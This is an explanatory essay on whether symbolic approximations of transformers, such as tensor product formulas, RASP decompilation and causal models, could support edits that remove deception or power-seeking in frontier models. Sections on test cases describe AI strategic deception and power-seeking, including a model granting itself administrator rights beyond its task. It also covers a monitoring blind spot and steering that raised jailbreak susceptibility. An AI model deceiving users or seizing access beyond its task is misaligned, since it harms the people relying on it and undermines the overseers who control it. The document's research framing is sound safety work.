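# Whether symbolic approximations of transformers can scale to editing deception or power-seeking in frontier models

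## What symbolic approximations are and what it means to edit a model through one

A symbolic approximation of a neural network is a formula, program or small causal model that imitates part of the network's internal processing, using variables that a person can name. The network is usually a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, fit these approximations partly to understand a network and partly to control it. If they have correctly identified what an internal quantity represents, changing that quantity should change the model's behaviour in a way they can predict. Such edits already work on arithmetic, lists, short pieces of code and simple sentences. It is still an open question whether they could work on deception or power-seeking in frontier models, the most capable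 models of the day.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer produces one vector per token, and these vectors are the model's activations.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers fit together. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so the activation at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The paper calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models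 and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers also contain attention heads, which move information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence can hold facts about the first word.

A representation intervention changes a model's activations while it runs. The researcher replaces the vector for one or more tokens at some layer, and the remaining layers compute from the new vectors. The weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, don't change, so the edit lasts only for that run.

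Suppose a small network has learned to reverse lists of letters, so that given Q M Z it outputs Z M Q, and that it stores the whole list in one activation before producing any output. A researcher wants it to behave as if the list had been Q M U, without changing the input. The activation is a vector of a few hundred numbers, and nothing marks which of them hold the third letter. Probably no particular ones do. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the behaviour exactly the same. So the researcher needs an account of how the vector encodes the list.

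### A formula, a program, a causal model

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, supply that account as a formula. They split the list into fillers (the letters) and roles (the positions), give each filler and each role a vector of its own, multiply each filler with its role, and add up the products:

activation ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

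Here fᵢ is a filler vector, rᵢ is the vector of its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. W and b reshape the total to fit the network. In the simplest case, each letter is its number in the alphabet and each position has its own slot, so Q M Z becomes [17, 13, 26]. Subtracting [0, 0, 26] and adding [0, 0, 21] turns Z into U. In a real network, W stretches and rotates the space, so the same edit changes every number in the vector a little, but it still subtracts the vector for "Z in third place" and adds the vector for "U in third place".

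McCoy and colleagues fit the formula with a method called DISCOVER, then check it by feeding the formula's vector to the rest of the network in place of the network's own vector. For one type of list-reversing network, with positions counted from both ends of the list, the output stayed correct on at least 99.98% of test lists in each of the ten copies they trained.

A program describes the steps instead. For reversal, it could be a single line that fills output slot i of a list of length n with the letter at input position n + 1 − i. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as programs in a dialect of RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They count a program as faithful when it gives the same answers as the network on at least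 90% of inputs. The method often produced short, readable programs from networks that could handle inputs longer than those in their training data, but it failed on networks that couldn't.

The remaining form is a causal model, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define in *Causal Abstraction* as a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value. For the reversing network, the variables might be FIRST, SECOND and THIRD plus three output slots, with the first output slot copying THIRD. Setting THIRD to U makes the causal model output U M Q. The causal model counts as a faithful simplification of the network, called a causal abstraction, if the matching intervention on the network's activations has the matching effect.

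These forms overlap a good deal, and all three could describe the same network, but they leave out different things. McCoy and colleagues say that their formula captures how the finished vector is organised, not how the network builds it. A program does specify the steps. A causal model need not specify the vector's organisation or the steps, as long as it correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

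### How this differs from steering, weight editing and training

Steering is the best-known way of changing activations without any such account. Most methods replace an activation h with h + αw, where w is a direction learned from examples and α sets the strength of the change (notation from Goyal and Daumé, 2026, *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*). A common choice for w is the average activation over examples that show some property minus the average over examples that don't. For the reversing network, w would be the average over lists that end in U minus the average over other lists, and one would increase α until the network outputs U first.

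The two methods are similar on paper, because subtracting "Z in third place" and adding "U in third place" also amounts to adding one fixed vector. The formula gives a reason for choosing that vector, sets its size (so there is no α to tune), and predicts everything else the model does with the third letter. If the same network could also copy lists, an edit that really changed the third letter should make it write U M Q when reversing and Q M U when copying. An edit that only pushed the network towards writing U first would pass the reversal test too, but the network would not write Q M U when copying.

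Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran such an experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained language models with 7 billion parameters to track a state through a series of moves, writing down the state after each move. Then they changed the internal record of one state without changing the visible text. In their main model, the next step followed from the altered state on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for equally complex edits in random directions. When they swapped the upcoming move, the answer changed accordingly.

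A steering vector also produced the target answer on 64% of new items in the first version, but only about 6 to 13% of the vector lay in the directions that carried the state. In two language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating into Spanish, the steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the change the model typically makes between the two conditions. Shih and colleagues caution that later layers might still convert the steering vector's effect into a proper change of state, and that they had picked settings where steering was strong. Still, a target answer after an edit is weak evidence that the edit changed what it was supposed to change.

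Weight editing changes the model itself, so the edit affects every later run without being reapplied. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes a knowledge edit as an intervention that produces new parameters to change behaviour on one target fact. Naseem's survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), lists as a limitation that these methods mainly edit facts. Further training also changes the weights, but it works from examples or rewards and needs no theory of the model's internals, which is a large practical advantage. However, a trainer who sees the unwanted behaviour disappear doesn't know which internal quantity changed, or whether the behaviour is gone or now depends on a condition nobody tested.

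### Three things "scale" can mean

People who ask whether these methods scale may mean to larger models, to a wider range of inputs, or to more abstract variables.

Researchers have made real progress on model size. McCoy and colleagues went from small letter-shuffling networks to seven language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Their detailed study of one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, took a little over 3,000 hours of GPU time. Huang and colleagues' method is harder to scale, because the program they first extract grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and they must prune it before anyone can read it.

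GPT-OSS-20b is much larger than a list-reversing network, but the arithmetic problems McCoy and colleagues gave it took only two forms, a × b + c and a + b × c, with whole numbers from −9 to 9. The best-fitting roles were also specific to each task, and the researchers had to define them by hand. Huang and colleagues' programs, by contrast, apply to inputs of any length the network can take, but the networks are tiny.

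Anyone can read the correct value of "third letter" off the list, but "what the model wants the user to believe" is more abstract, and there is nothing comparable to check it against. A larger model or more varied prompts wouldn't change that, so tracking the third letter perfectly in any model, on any list, would bring a researcher no closer to editing deception.

### What an edit for safety has to achieve

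To matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, an edit must meet four requirements: it must change the target behaviour, work on inputs not used to construct it, leave other behaviour intact, and change what the model does, not just how it talks.

The usual tests can miss damage to behaviour that an edit should leave alone. Goyal and Daumé separate general abilities, such as fluency and mathematics, from behaviour closely related to the target, and test whether that related behaviour survives unusual or hostile inputs. They steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, so the edit passed the usual tests. But the models became much easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick into harmful answers with specially written prompts.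 Both the behaviour an edit should change and the behaviour it should leave alone therefore need to hold up on new inputs. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* sensibly recommends comparing the model's behaviour before and after the edit, because a score against correct answers can stay high while behaviour on unrelated questions shifts substantially.

In the reversing network, an edit would fail the requirement about talk if the model, when asked, named U as the third letter but still reversed the list to Z M Q. Similarly, *The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) reports that giving a model a persona shifted its self-descriptions in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examines the same problem inside the network, comparing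 how nine steering methods affect both what models report about themselves and what they do. By contrast, in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering along an "altruism" direction made models both more generous in games where they divided up to $100 and more altruistic in tone, although very strong steering produced mismatches between the stated reasoning and the final choice. An edit to activations can therefore change decisions, but checking that it has requires measuring the decisions themselves.

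### Deception and power-seeking as test cases

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and hallucinations (fluent output with no basis in fact). It probably also excludes reflexes, such as a model's trained habit of giving wrong answers to any user called Alice. Role-play is a grey area because a model that plays a lying character on request may not be trying to fool anybody. Smith and colleagues suggest telling these cases apart by changing what the model believes about its situation and checking whether its behaviour adjusts. For example, a poker player who is bluffing would stop if they learned that their opponent had seen the cards.

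Other definitions are less demanding. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is intended to be accepted by the receiver. A model that sincerely repeats a falsehood is therefore inaccurate but honest. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) drops intent and defines a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefits the sender. That definition is reasonable for tallying harms but less useful for planning an edit, because behaviours with the same effect on the user could have nothing in common inside the network. The definition of Smith and colleagues at least identifies something an edit could target, so it serves as the working definition of deception.

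Power-seeking here means acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the assigned task requires, a definition taken from *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026). That study put models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and examined the commands they ran. For example, a model told to create a read-only account for an auditor goes beyond the task if it also grants itself unrestricted administrator rights, whatever reasons it gives. By contrast, the "power-seeking inclination" test in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is a questionnaire about the model's interest in influence and authority. An edit could transform the model's answers without changing its commands. Across 2,800 tasks and seven frontier models, Azarm and colleagues estimated power-seeking at between 0 and about 5% per model. Those low rates are somewhat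 reassuring, but they leave few natural examples for fitting an approximation to the behaviour.

Researchers disagree about whether symbolic edits could ever pass such tests. Some think large models already contain symbolic structure that can be edited, so the task is to extend what works. Others think complete algorithms are worth recovering even if, for years, they come only from models far smaller than the frontier. A third group thinks steering, monitoring and further training are a better use of effort. The disagreement depends on four questions: whether deception and power-seeking can be written as symbolic variables at all, whether an approximation that closely fits a network shows how the network works, whether finer edits have fewer side effects than steering, and what it would take to scale to frontier models.

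## The case that large models contain symbolic structure that can be edited

The main evidence for editable symbolic structure comes from McCoy and colleagues, who argue that neural networks trained on ordinary data learn to store information as fillers bound to roles, without being designed to. If they are right, a large model already contains and relies on this structure, so a researcher who wants to edit the model has to find the structure rather than impose one.

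### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding up one vector per word. With cats = (2, 1), chase = (0, 2) and dogs = (1, 3), "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become (3, 6), because addition ignores order. A system that represents which things are present also needs to record which position each one occupies, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem. The same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

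*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's plan to deceive its user involves exactly the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. The paper tested three language models with up to 27 billion parameters on simpler sentences, such as ones about who treated whom. A linear classifier could read each entity's role almost perfectly from the full residual stream. It failed on a small part of the stream that other researchers had proposed monitoring because its contents translate easily into words, and it did worse there than on a random part of the same size. So these models record who does what to whom, but a monitor that read only the easily translated part would miss it.

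A network could avoid the binding problem by giving every combination its own vector, so that "cats as subject" and "cats as object" are two unrelated concepts. McCoy and colleagues doubt that large models do this, because it would take a separate vector for every word in every position it could fill. They also tested the idea directly on combinations that were new to their formula.

### Tensor products in small numbers

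Their formula, W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, builds on the tensor product representation (TPR), which Paul Smolensky, one of the study's authors, proposed in the late 1980s. A small example shows how it keeps the two sentences apart. Leave out the verb, which is the same in both, and give the subject role the vector (1, 1) and the object role the vector (1, −1). Each filler's tensor product with its role is then two rows of two numbers, one row for each number in the filler. Adding up the products for the two nouns gives the third line of this table:

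| | "cats chase dogs" | "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | cats: (2, 2), (1, 1) | dogs: (1, 1), (3, 3) |
| Object | dogs: (1, −1), (3, −3) | cats: (2, −2), (1, −1) |
| Sum | (3, 1), (4, −2) | (3, −1), (4, 2) |
| After applying W and b | (6, 10, 1, 5) | (2, 8, 9, 9) |

The first numbers in the rows of the sum, 3 and 4, are the same for both sentences because they are cats plus dogs. The second number in each row changes sign when the nouns are swapped, so it encodes who chases whom.

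Recovering a filler from the sum, called unbinding, is easy. In the first sum, averaging the two numbers in each row gives (2, 1), the vector for cats, the subject. Taking half their difference gives (1, 3), the vector for dogs. Unbinding is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

In the last line of the table, W and b obscure this arrangement. W adds to each of the four numbers twice the next one (for the last number, twice the first), and b then adds 1 to each. It isn't obvious that the result, (6, 10, 1, 5), encodes a sentence, but a later layer could undo the mixing with simple arithmetic.

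In the same example, an edit that turns "cats chase dogs" into "cats chase birds", with birds = (2, 2), subtracts the transformed product for dogs as object and adds the one for birds as object. The net change is (−1, −3, 1, 3), and the result is (5, 7, 2, 8), exactly the vector the formula assigns to "cats chase birds".

### Fitting the formula to a network

Thomas McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky introduced DISCOVER in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), for recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. The method has four steps:

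1. Decide what the fillers are and choose a role scheme, which is a rule for labelling positions.
2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the network's own, as measured by mean squared error.
3. Feed the formula's vector to the rest of the network in place of the real one.
4. Count how often the network still gives the whole correct answer on test inputs. This share is the approximation accuracy.

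The choice of role scheme matters a great deal. For lists of letters, McCoy and colleagues compared five, which label the letter M in the list Q M Z C as follows:

| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | one letter before it, two after it | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
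| Bag of words | present | 1 |

They trained four kinds of network, including transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, and tried each scheme on all four. One kind was a transformer modified so that a single vector had to carry the entire list. The bidirectional scheme worked in all twelve combinations of network and task, with an average approximation accuracy of 97.3% in the worst and above 99% in the other eleven.

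The bag-of-words scheme did badly on all three tasks, as expected, because all three depend on order. It fitted reasonably well when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the input order doesn't matter. The neighbours scheme always did worse than the bidirectional one despite having 35 times as many roles, so having more numbers to adjust isn't enough to produce a good fit.

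The formula also doesn't fit every network. With left-to-right roles, for example, it requires that the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, equals the vector for V M Z. A network doesn't have to satisfy that equation, and the reversing network from the previous section didn't satisfy it closely enough for left-to-right roles to work.

### Seven language models and their full stops

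A language model produces many vectors, so the first difficulty is knowing which to examine. McCoy and colleagues started with the vector at the full stop, the earliest token at which the whole sentence is available. To check that this vector encodes the sentence, they trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the sentence from it. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right and in order. The transformer correctly reconstructed all sentences like "The spy helped the poet." It typically did the same for more than 85% of noun lists and more than half of the sentences with more complicated grammar.

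They then replaced the reader's input with vectors from the formula. The reader still made no mistakes on the simple sentences for any of the seven language models. On lists, the formula's vectors worked about as well as the real ones. On the complicated sentences, roles based on word order did much better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers retrained the reader to output a grammatical analysis. In these models, the full stop apparently records word order more than grammar.

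McCoy and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this experiment. They checked the answers of the reader they had trained, not those of the language model, so the language model might store a sentence neatly at the full stop and never use it.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS-20b

To close the gap, they had a language model do the reading. They gave GPT-OSS-20b arithmetic problems, syllogisms, short Python programs and three grammar exercises: changing active sentences to passive, past tense to present, and statements to questions. GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passive sentences, and more than 96% of the items in each of the other tasks.

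Next they replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the input, at all 25 layers, with vectors from the formula, so the model had to produce its answer from those. They left alone only the fixed instructions and worked examples at the start of the prompt. With the best role scheme, the model's average accuracy stayed close to normal on all six tasks. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

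That role scheme assumes that each token's vector holds the token and all the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" also contains "spy", with a role that amounts to "the subject noun, as recorded at the object noun". Schemes with only one filler per token did worse, so the vectors do seem to combine several pieces of information. For the grammar tasks, roles based only on word order came close to the best scheme, so GPT-OSS may have been mostly tracking word order there too.

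The formula replaced GPT-OSS's reading of the problem. It only adds up separate contributions, so it cannot multiply 3 by −4, and GPT-OSS must have done the multiplication itself, using the vectors it was given. Much of the reading that the formula supplied came from the researchers. In the arithmetic task, for instance, a number's role records its place in the expression, whether it is negative, and which operators have come before it. The result therefore shows that GPT-OSS can work from an input represented in this way, and that its own representation is close to this one, but it doesn't show how GPT-OSS gets from that representation to the answer.

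### Constituent surgery

Replacing a whole vector is a blunt test, because it doesn't reveal whether the model treats the parts of the vector as parts. Constituent surgery, which Paul Soulos and colleagues first used in 2020, changes one part and leaves the rest. To replace a filler, the researcher computes

new activation = old activation − W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r)

and to move a filler to another position, the researcher keeps f and changes r instead:

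new activation = old activation − W(f ⊗ r_old) + W(f ⊗ r_new)

Given −2 + 3 * −4, GPT-OSS should answer −14. If an edit replaces 3 with 8, the answer should become −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", an edit can move "polite" from the object to the subject. GPT-OSS should then behave as though the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

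In GPT-OSS a single edit touches many vectors. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", McCoy and colleagues had to edit the vectors for "spy", "helped", the second "the", "poet" and the full stop, at every layer, because each of them should contain a trace of "spy". They tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. Some of the kinds they describe in detail:

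| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Replace a letter in a Python list | 99% |
| Change how many times a function repeats a list | 100% |
| Change which function the program calls | 95% |
| Change which list the function receives | 96% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98% |
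| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

Nearly all of these are above the overall average, so some of the other kinds must have gone noticeably worse.

The relative clauses are perhaps the most impressive case. GPT-OSS had to put a past-tense sentence into the present. The edit moved the relative clause to a different noun, and GPT-OSS then changed a verb in the output from singular to plural to agree with that noun. This is the kind of result to expect if the edit changed the model's representation of the sentence.

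McCoy and colleagues also repeated the edits while changing only the vectors of the target tokens. Replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but moving a filler to a new position succeeded much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself but spread the sentence's structure over many tokens. If deception depends on who is misleading whom, a safety edit would be a structural edit, and changing a single token's vector would probably work poorly.

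### Grammar or word order?

Since roles based on word order had fitted the grammar tasks almost as well, a sceptic could say that the structural edits simply moved words from one numbered slot to another. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that are identical in terms of word order but different in grammar. Take these two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
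- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from the fifth position to the eighth. But the move ends at the direct object in the first sentence and starts there in the second. If GPT-OSS relied only on word order, the edit made for one sentence should work just as well on the other.

Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the type of sentence they were made for. When the researchers swapped edits between sentence types, those involving prepositional phrases, as in the example, worked at most 7% of the time, but those involving relative clauses worked up to 61% of the time. So GPT-OSS uses grammatical positions, but at least some of its representations seem to mix them with word order, and an edit that targets a grammatical position can have effects where it shouldn't.

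### Combinations the formula has never seen

This doesn't yet rule out that a model stores "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as unrelated concepts, because a formula with enough dimensions could learn a separate vector for each combination and still fit well. The difference shows up only on combinations the formula wasn't fitted to. The formula can predict a new combination such as "C in third place" only if the network builds it from a general vector for C and a general vector for third place, which it can learn from other examples.

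McCoy and colleagues therefore refitted the formula with some pairs of letter and position withheld. Suppose the fitting data never had A in first place, C in third or D in fourth, and the test list is A M C D Q W. Without systematic binding, the best strategy is to place M, Q and W correctly and guess the order of the other three letters. There are 3! = 6 possible orders, so the guess is right one time in six. With n unseen pairs, the chance is 1/n!, which is less than 1% for five pairs.

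The formula beat this baseline for almost every network. With five unseen pairs, it scored 86% to 90% on full-stop vectors from the three language models used to tune the method. These scores required a penalty on unnecessary dimensions in the formula, without which the score was zero. In GPT-OSS, the tuning runs with two unseen pairs scored 94% on syllogisms and about 100% on code and the grammar tasks, against a baseline of 50%.

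Arithmetic was the exception, with a score of only 43% in the tuning run and a final test result that didn't clearly beat the baseline. Edits to arithmetic problems were still among the most reliable, at 97.8%. One possible explanation is that GPT-OSS stores each digit in each position as a separate unit, which would be feasible with ten digits and three positions. Edits can evidently succeed even when there is no good evidence that the model binds fillers to roles in a general way.

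To check the test, McCoy and colleagues built two networks whose structure they knew in advance. One encoded lists with tensor products, and the other gave every combination of letter and position its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both well when it had seen all the combinations. When some were missing, it succeeded on the network with tensor products and failed completely on the other. High approximation accuracy is therefore weak evidence of systematic binding unless it holds for combinations DISCOVER has not seen.

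This is puzzling because many earlier studies found that neural networks handle new combinations badly. In one, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might build systematic representations only for combinations in its training data. The tests with withheld pairs can't rule this out, because the researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula, not from the network. If so, an edit could write a vector that follows the formula but represents a situation absent from the model's training, and the later layers might not process it correctly.

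### Why "approximately" symbolic

Cognitive scientists have argued for decades about whether neural networks make symbols unnecessary. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that some of the best evidence for symbols in the human mind was people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly, and argue that modern networks have similar abilities. One could conclude either that symbols are no longer needed or that the networks must have built a symbol system inside themselves. McCoy and colleagues defend a position in between, which Smolensky called limitivism, that networks come close to being symbol systems but don't fully become them.

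The edits' success rate fits this view. It is far too high for the symbols to be only a metaphor, but it should be closer to 100% than to 90% if GPT-OSS handled symbols as a computer program does.

McCoy and colleagues put more weight on a stranger result from the full-stop experiments. For complicated sentences, the reader they had trained on real vectors did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's own vectors and 96% from the formula's. They think the real vectors contain the symbolic structure in a noisy form, and that the reader learned to rely on this structure, so it did better when the formula supplied a clean copy.

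That explanation is plausible, but the formula also had the advantage of receiving every word and its position as input. If GPT-OSS no longer represented an adjective by the time it reached the full stop, the formula would have put it back. The 96% therefore shows that the reader can use the formula's kind of structure very well, but not how much of the sentence GPT-OSS had kept.

Someone editing a model can ignore what the formula leaves out if it is only noise. McCoy and colleagues suspect that it is more than noise, because it may let a network combine strict rules with looser, statistical judgement. Deciding whether to mislead someone looks more like a judgement than like reversing a list. If that decision depends on what the formula leaves out, constituent surgery can't edit it.

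### Support from other methods

The paper is only a few months old, so there has been little time for independent tests. Zhang and McCoy (2026) offer a different sort of support in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They show mathematically that several popular interpretability methods should work if activations have the structure of a TPR, then build working versions of those methods from the formula alone.

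In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In Zhang and McCoy's example, the model reads "the actor will see the student" and must complete a passive version of the sentence. Copying in an activation from a run about a linguist can make it answer "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change from the formula, as W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject), without the run about the linguist. Across all layers and token positions, the effects of the calculated patches matched those of the real ones almost exactly, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models they tested.

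Zhang and McCoy did the same for linear probes, which are classifiers that read a property off an activation. They constructed a probe for the subject and a probe for the object from one shared set of filler vectors, and in most cases the constructed probes were about as accurate as trained ones. They also constructed sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, many of which people can label in words. In all six models they examined, the features of the constructed SAEs matched the intended word-and-position concepts better than those of ordinary SAEs did. This comparison rather favors the formula, because they supplied it with the concepts in advance, while the ordinary SAEs were trained without them.

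For models that specialise in turning sentences into vectors, the formula explained more than 90% of the variation in activations. For language models, the paper reports only that it explained more than 60%, yet the calculated patches worked almost perfectly. This may be the paper's most useful result for editing. An edit adds a difference to the model's own activation and leaves everything else in place, including whatever the formula fails to explain, so it can succeed with a loose overall fit as long as that difference is right.

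Zhang and McCoy used sentences with a single fixed pattern, and their study isn't independent confirmation because McCoy is an author of both studies. A separate group, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), reached a related view in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They used probes to read TPR-like information out of transformers, and they suggest that the directions researchers have found in language models may reflect some underlying structure. Probing is a weaker test than DISCOVER's, because a probe can succeed on a small part of an activation, whereas DISCOVER tries to rebuild the whole vector.

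### What the researcher still has to supply

The largest practical obstacle is that researchers must define roles by hand, which requires knowledge of each domain. For the Python task, McCoy and colleagues used 3,771 roles, such as the third token in the definition of a particular function. They defined the roles by hand so that they could study how networks store structure without also having to discover which structure was there. Soulos and colleagues showed in 2020 that the method can learn roles automatically in small recurrent networks, but nobody has yet done this for the tasks in GPT-OSS.

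A successful set of roles may also include distinctions the network doesn't use. Bidirectional roles can reproduce left-to-right ones if half of each label is ignored, so they would still pass the test on a network that tracked position only from the left. To find out what the network uses, one would have to remove parts of the formula until it stopped working. McCoy and colleagues did not attempt this, since they wanted to show that some formula of this kind fits. Someone editing the network needs to know which roles it uses, because a role that exists only in the formula gives them nothing to edit.

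The tasks are also ones where we would most expect to find symbols, because a short program could solve any of them perfectly. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and name tasks that are only partly systematic, including most uses of natural language, as an important next step. They also leave open how networks produce vectors with this structure when most have no built-in operation for tensor products, and how later layers use it.

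Finally, every filler in these experiments, such as the letter Z in third place, is either present or absent. A model's intention to mislead someone could instead be a matter of degree, or compete with an intention to help. The mathematics allows for this, because a role can hold a weighted blend of several fillers, and Smolensky and others have used such blends to describe human language. McCoy and colleagues propose extending DISCOVER to cover blends, but they have not yet tried this on a language model.

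## The case for recovering complete algorithms

Some researchers try to recover the whole algorithm that a network runs, in a form that a person can read and check. This would include how the network gets from a stored problem to its answer, which McCoy and colleagues' formula leaves out. So far this works only on networks far smaller than frontier models. The researchers think it deserves investment anyway, because a complete algorithm can settle questions that a partial account leaves open, and because lessons from small networks may carry over to large ones.

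### From transformer to program

Gail Weiss and colleagues designed the original RASP in 2021. Two years later, David Lindner and colleagues built a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers. Huang and colleagues do the reverse, which they call decompilation.

Their dialect, D-RASP, starts from two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. It has four main operations:

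- `select` scores every position so far by its relevance to the current one.
- `aggregate` averages a variable over those positions, using the scores as weights.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function to the values at a single position.
- `project` turns values into a score for each possible next token.

The first two together serve as an attention head, and the third serves as an MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token's vector at a time.

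A transformer built like GPT-2, a language model from 2019, can be translated into this language. Its residual stream is a running sum, so it can be written as separate terms, one for each route that information could have taken from the input through the attention heads. Each route becomes a variable. Huang and colleagues have to replace layer normalisation, which rescales each activation according to how spread out its numbers are, with a fixed linear operation. The translation is exact if and only if this replacement doesn't change the output.

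A four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. To prune it, the researchers attach adjustable gates to its parts and train the gates to shut off as many parts as possible while keeping the output close to the original. Three lines remain. A one-layer network for the same task starts as a 56-line program and shrinks to an equivalent three lines.

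Finally, they try to replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with simple primitives, such as "select the positions whose token equals the current one". The finished program must still match the network, including its mistakes, on 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the two make the same prediction at every position that mattered in training.

### A recovered program, line by line

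One of their networks learned to handle strings of nested brackets, at most four deep. At each step it outputs which tokens may come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. Every input begins with a start marker. The recovered program has four lines:

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)` | Averages over all positions so far with equal weight, so that a1 holds the share of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers |
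| `new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)` | Compares those shares and scores each possible next token |
| `logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))` | Passes the scores on unchanged |
| `prediction = sigmoid(logits1)` | Turns each score into a value between 0 and 1, for "not allowed" or "allowed" |

The second line allows a closing bracket when the share of opening brackets is larger than the share of closing ones, and allows the string to end when the two are equal. It allows another opening bracket only when the difference between them is less than four times the share of start markers.

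The start marker matters because averaging discards the counts. There is always exactly one start marker, so its share of the tokens can serve as a unit for counting brackets. After "( ) (", there are four tokens including the marker. Opening brackets make up 1/2 of them, closing brackets 1/4 and the marker 1/4. The difference between the brackets is 1/4, equal to the marker's share, so one bracket is still open. After "( ( ( (", the difference is 4/5 and the marker's share is 1/5, so four brackets are open. This is the network's limit, so it should not allow a fifth.

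This program is only partly symbolic, because its second line is still a learned function. Huang and colleagues worked out that function's rules by feeding it sample inputs and looking at the outputs. They could do this because its inputs and outputs now have plain meanings, unlike the network's own activations.

The program also suggests that one edit, doubling the start marker's share in a1, would let the network accept brackets up to eight deep without changing the rule for ending a string. This prediction could be wrong, since the learned function might behave differently on values that did not occur in training, but it is far more specific than any prediction we could make from a steering vector.

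### Which networks decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, then tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Some networks generalised to the longer inputs and others didn't. Their tasks included algorithmic ones, such as sorting and copying, and formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a fixed rule, like the nested brackets. The number that decompiled depended heavily on whether the network generalised:

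| | Generalised to longer inputs | Did not generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

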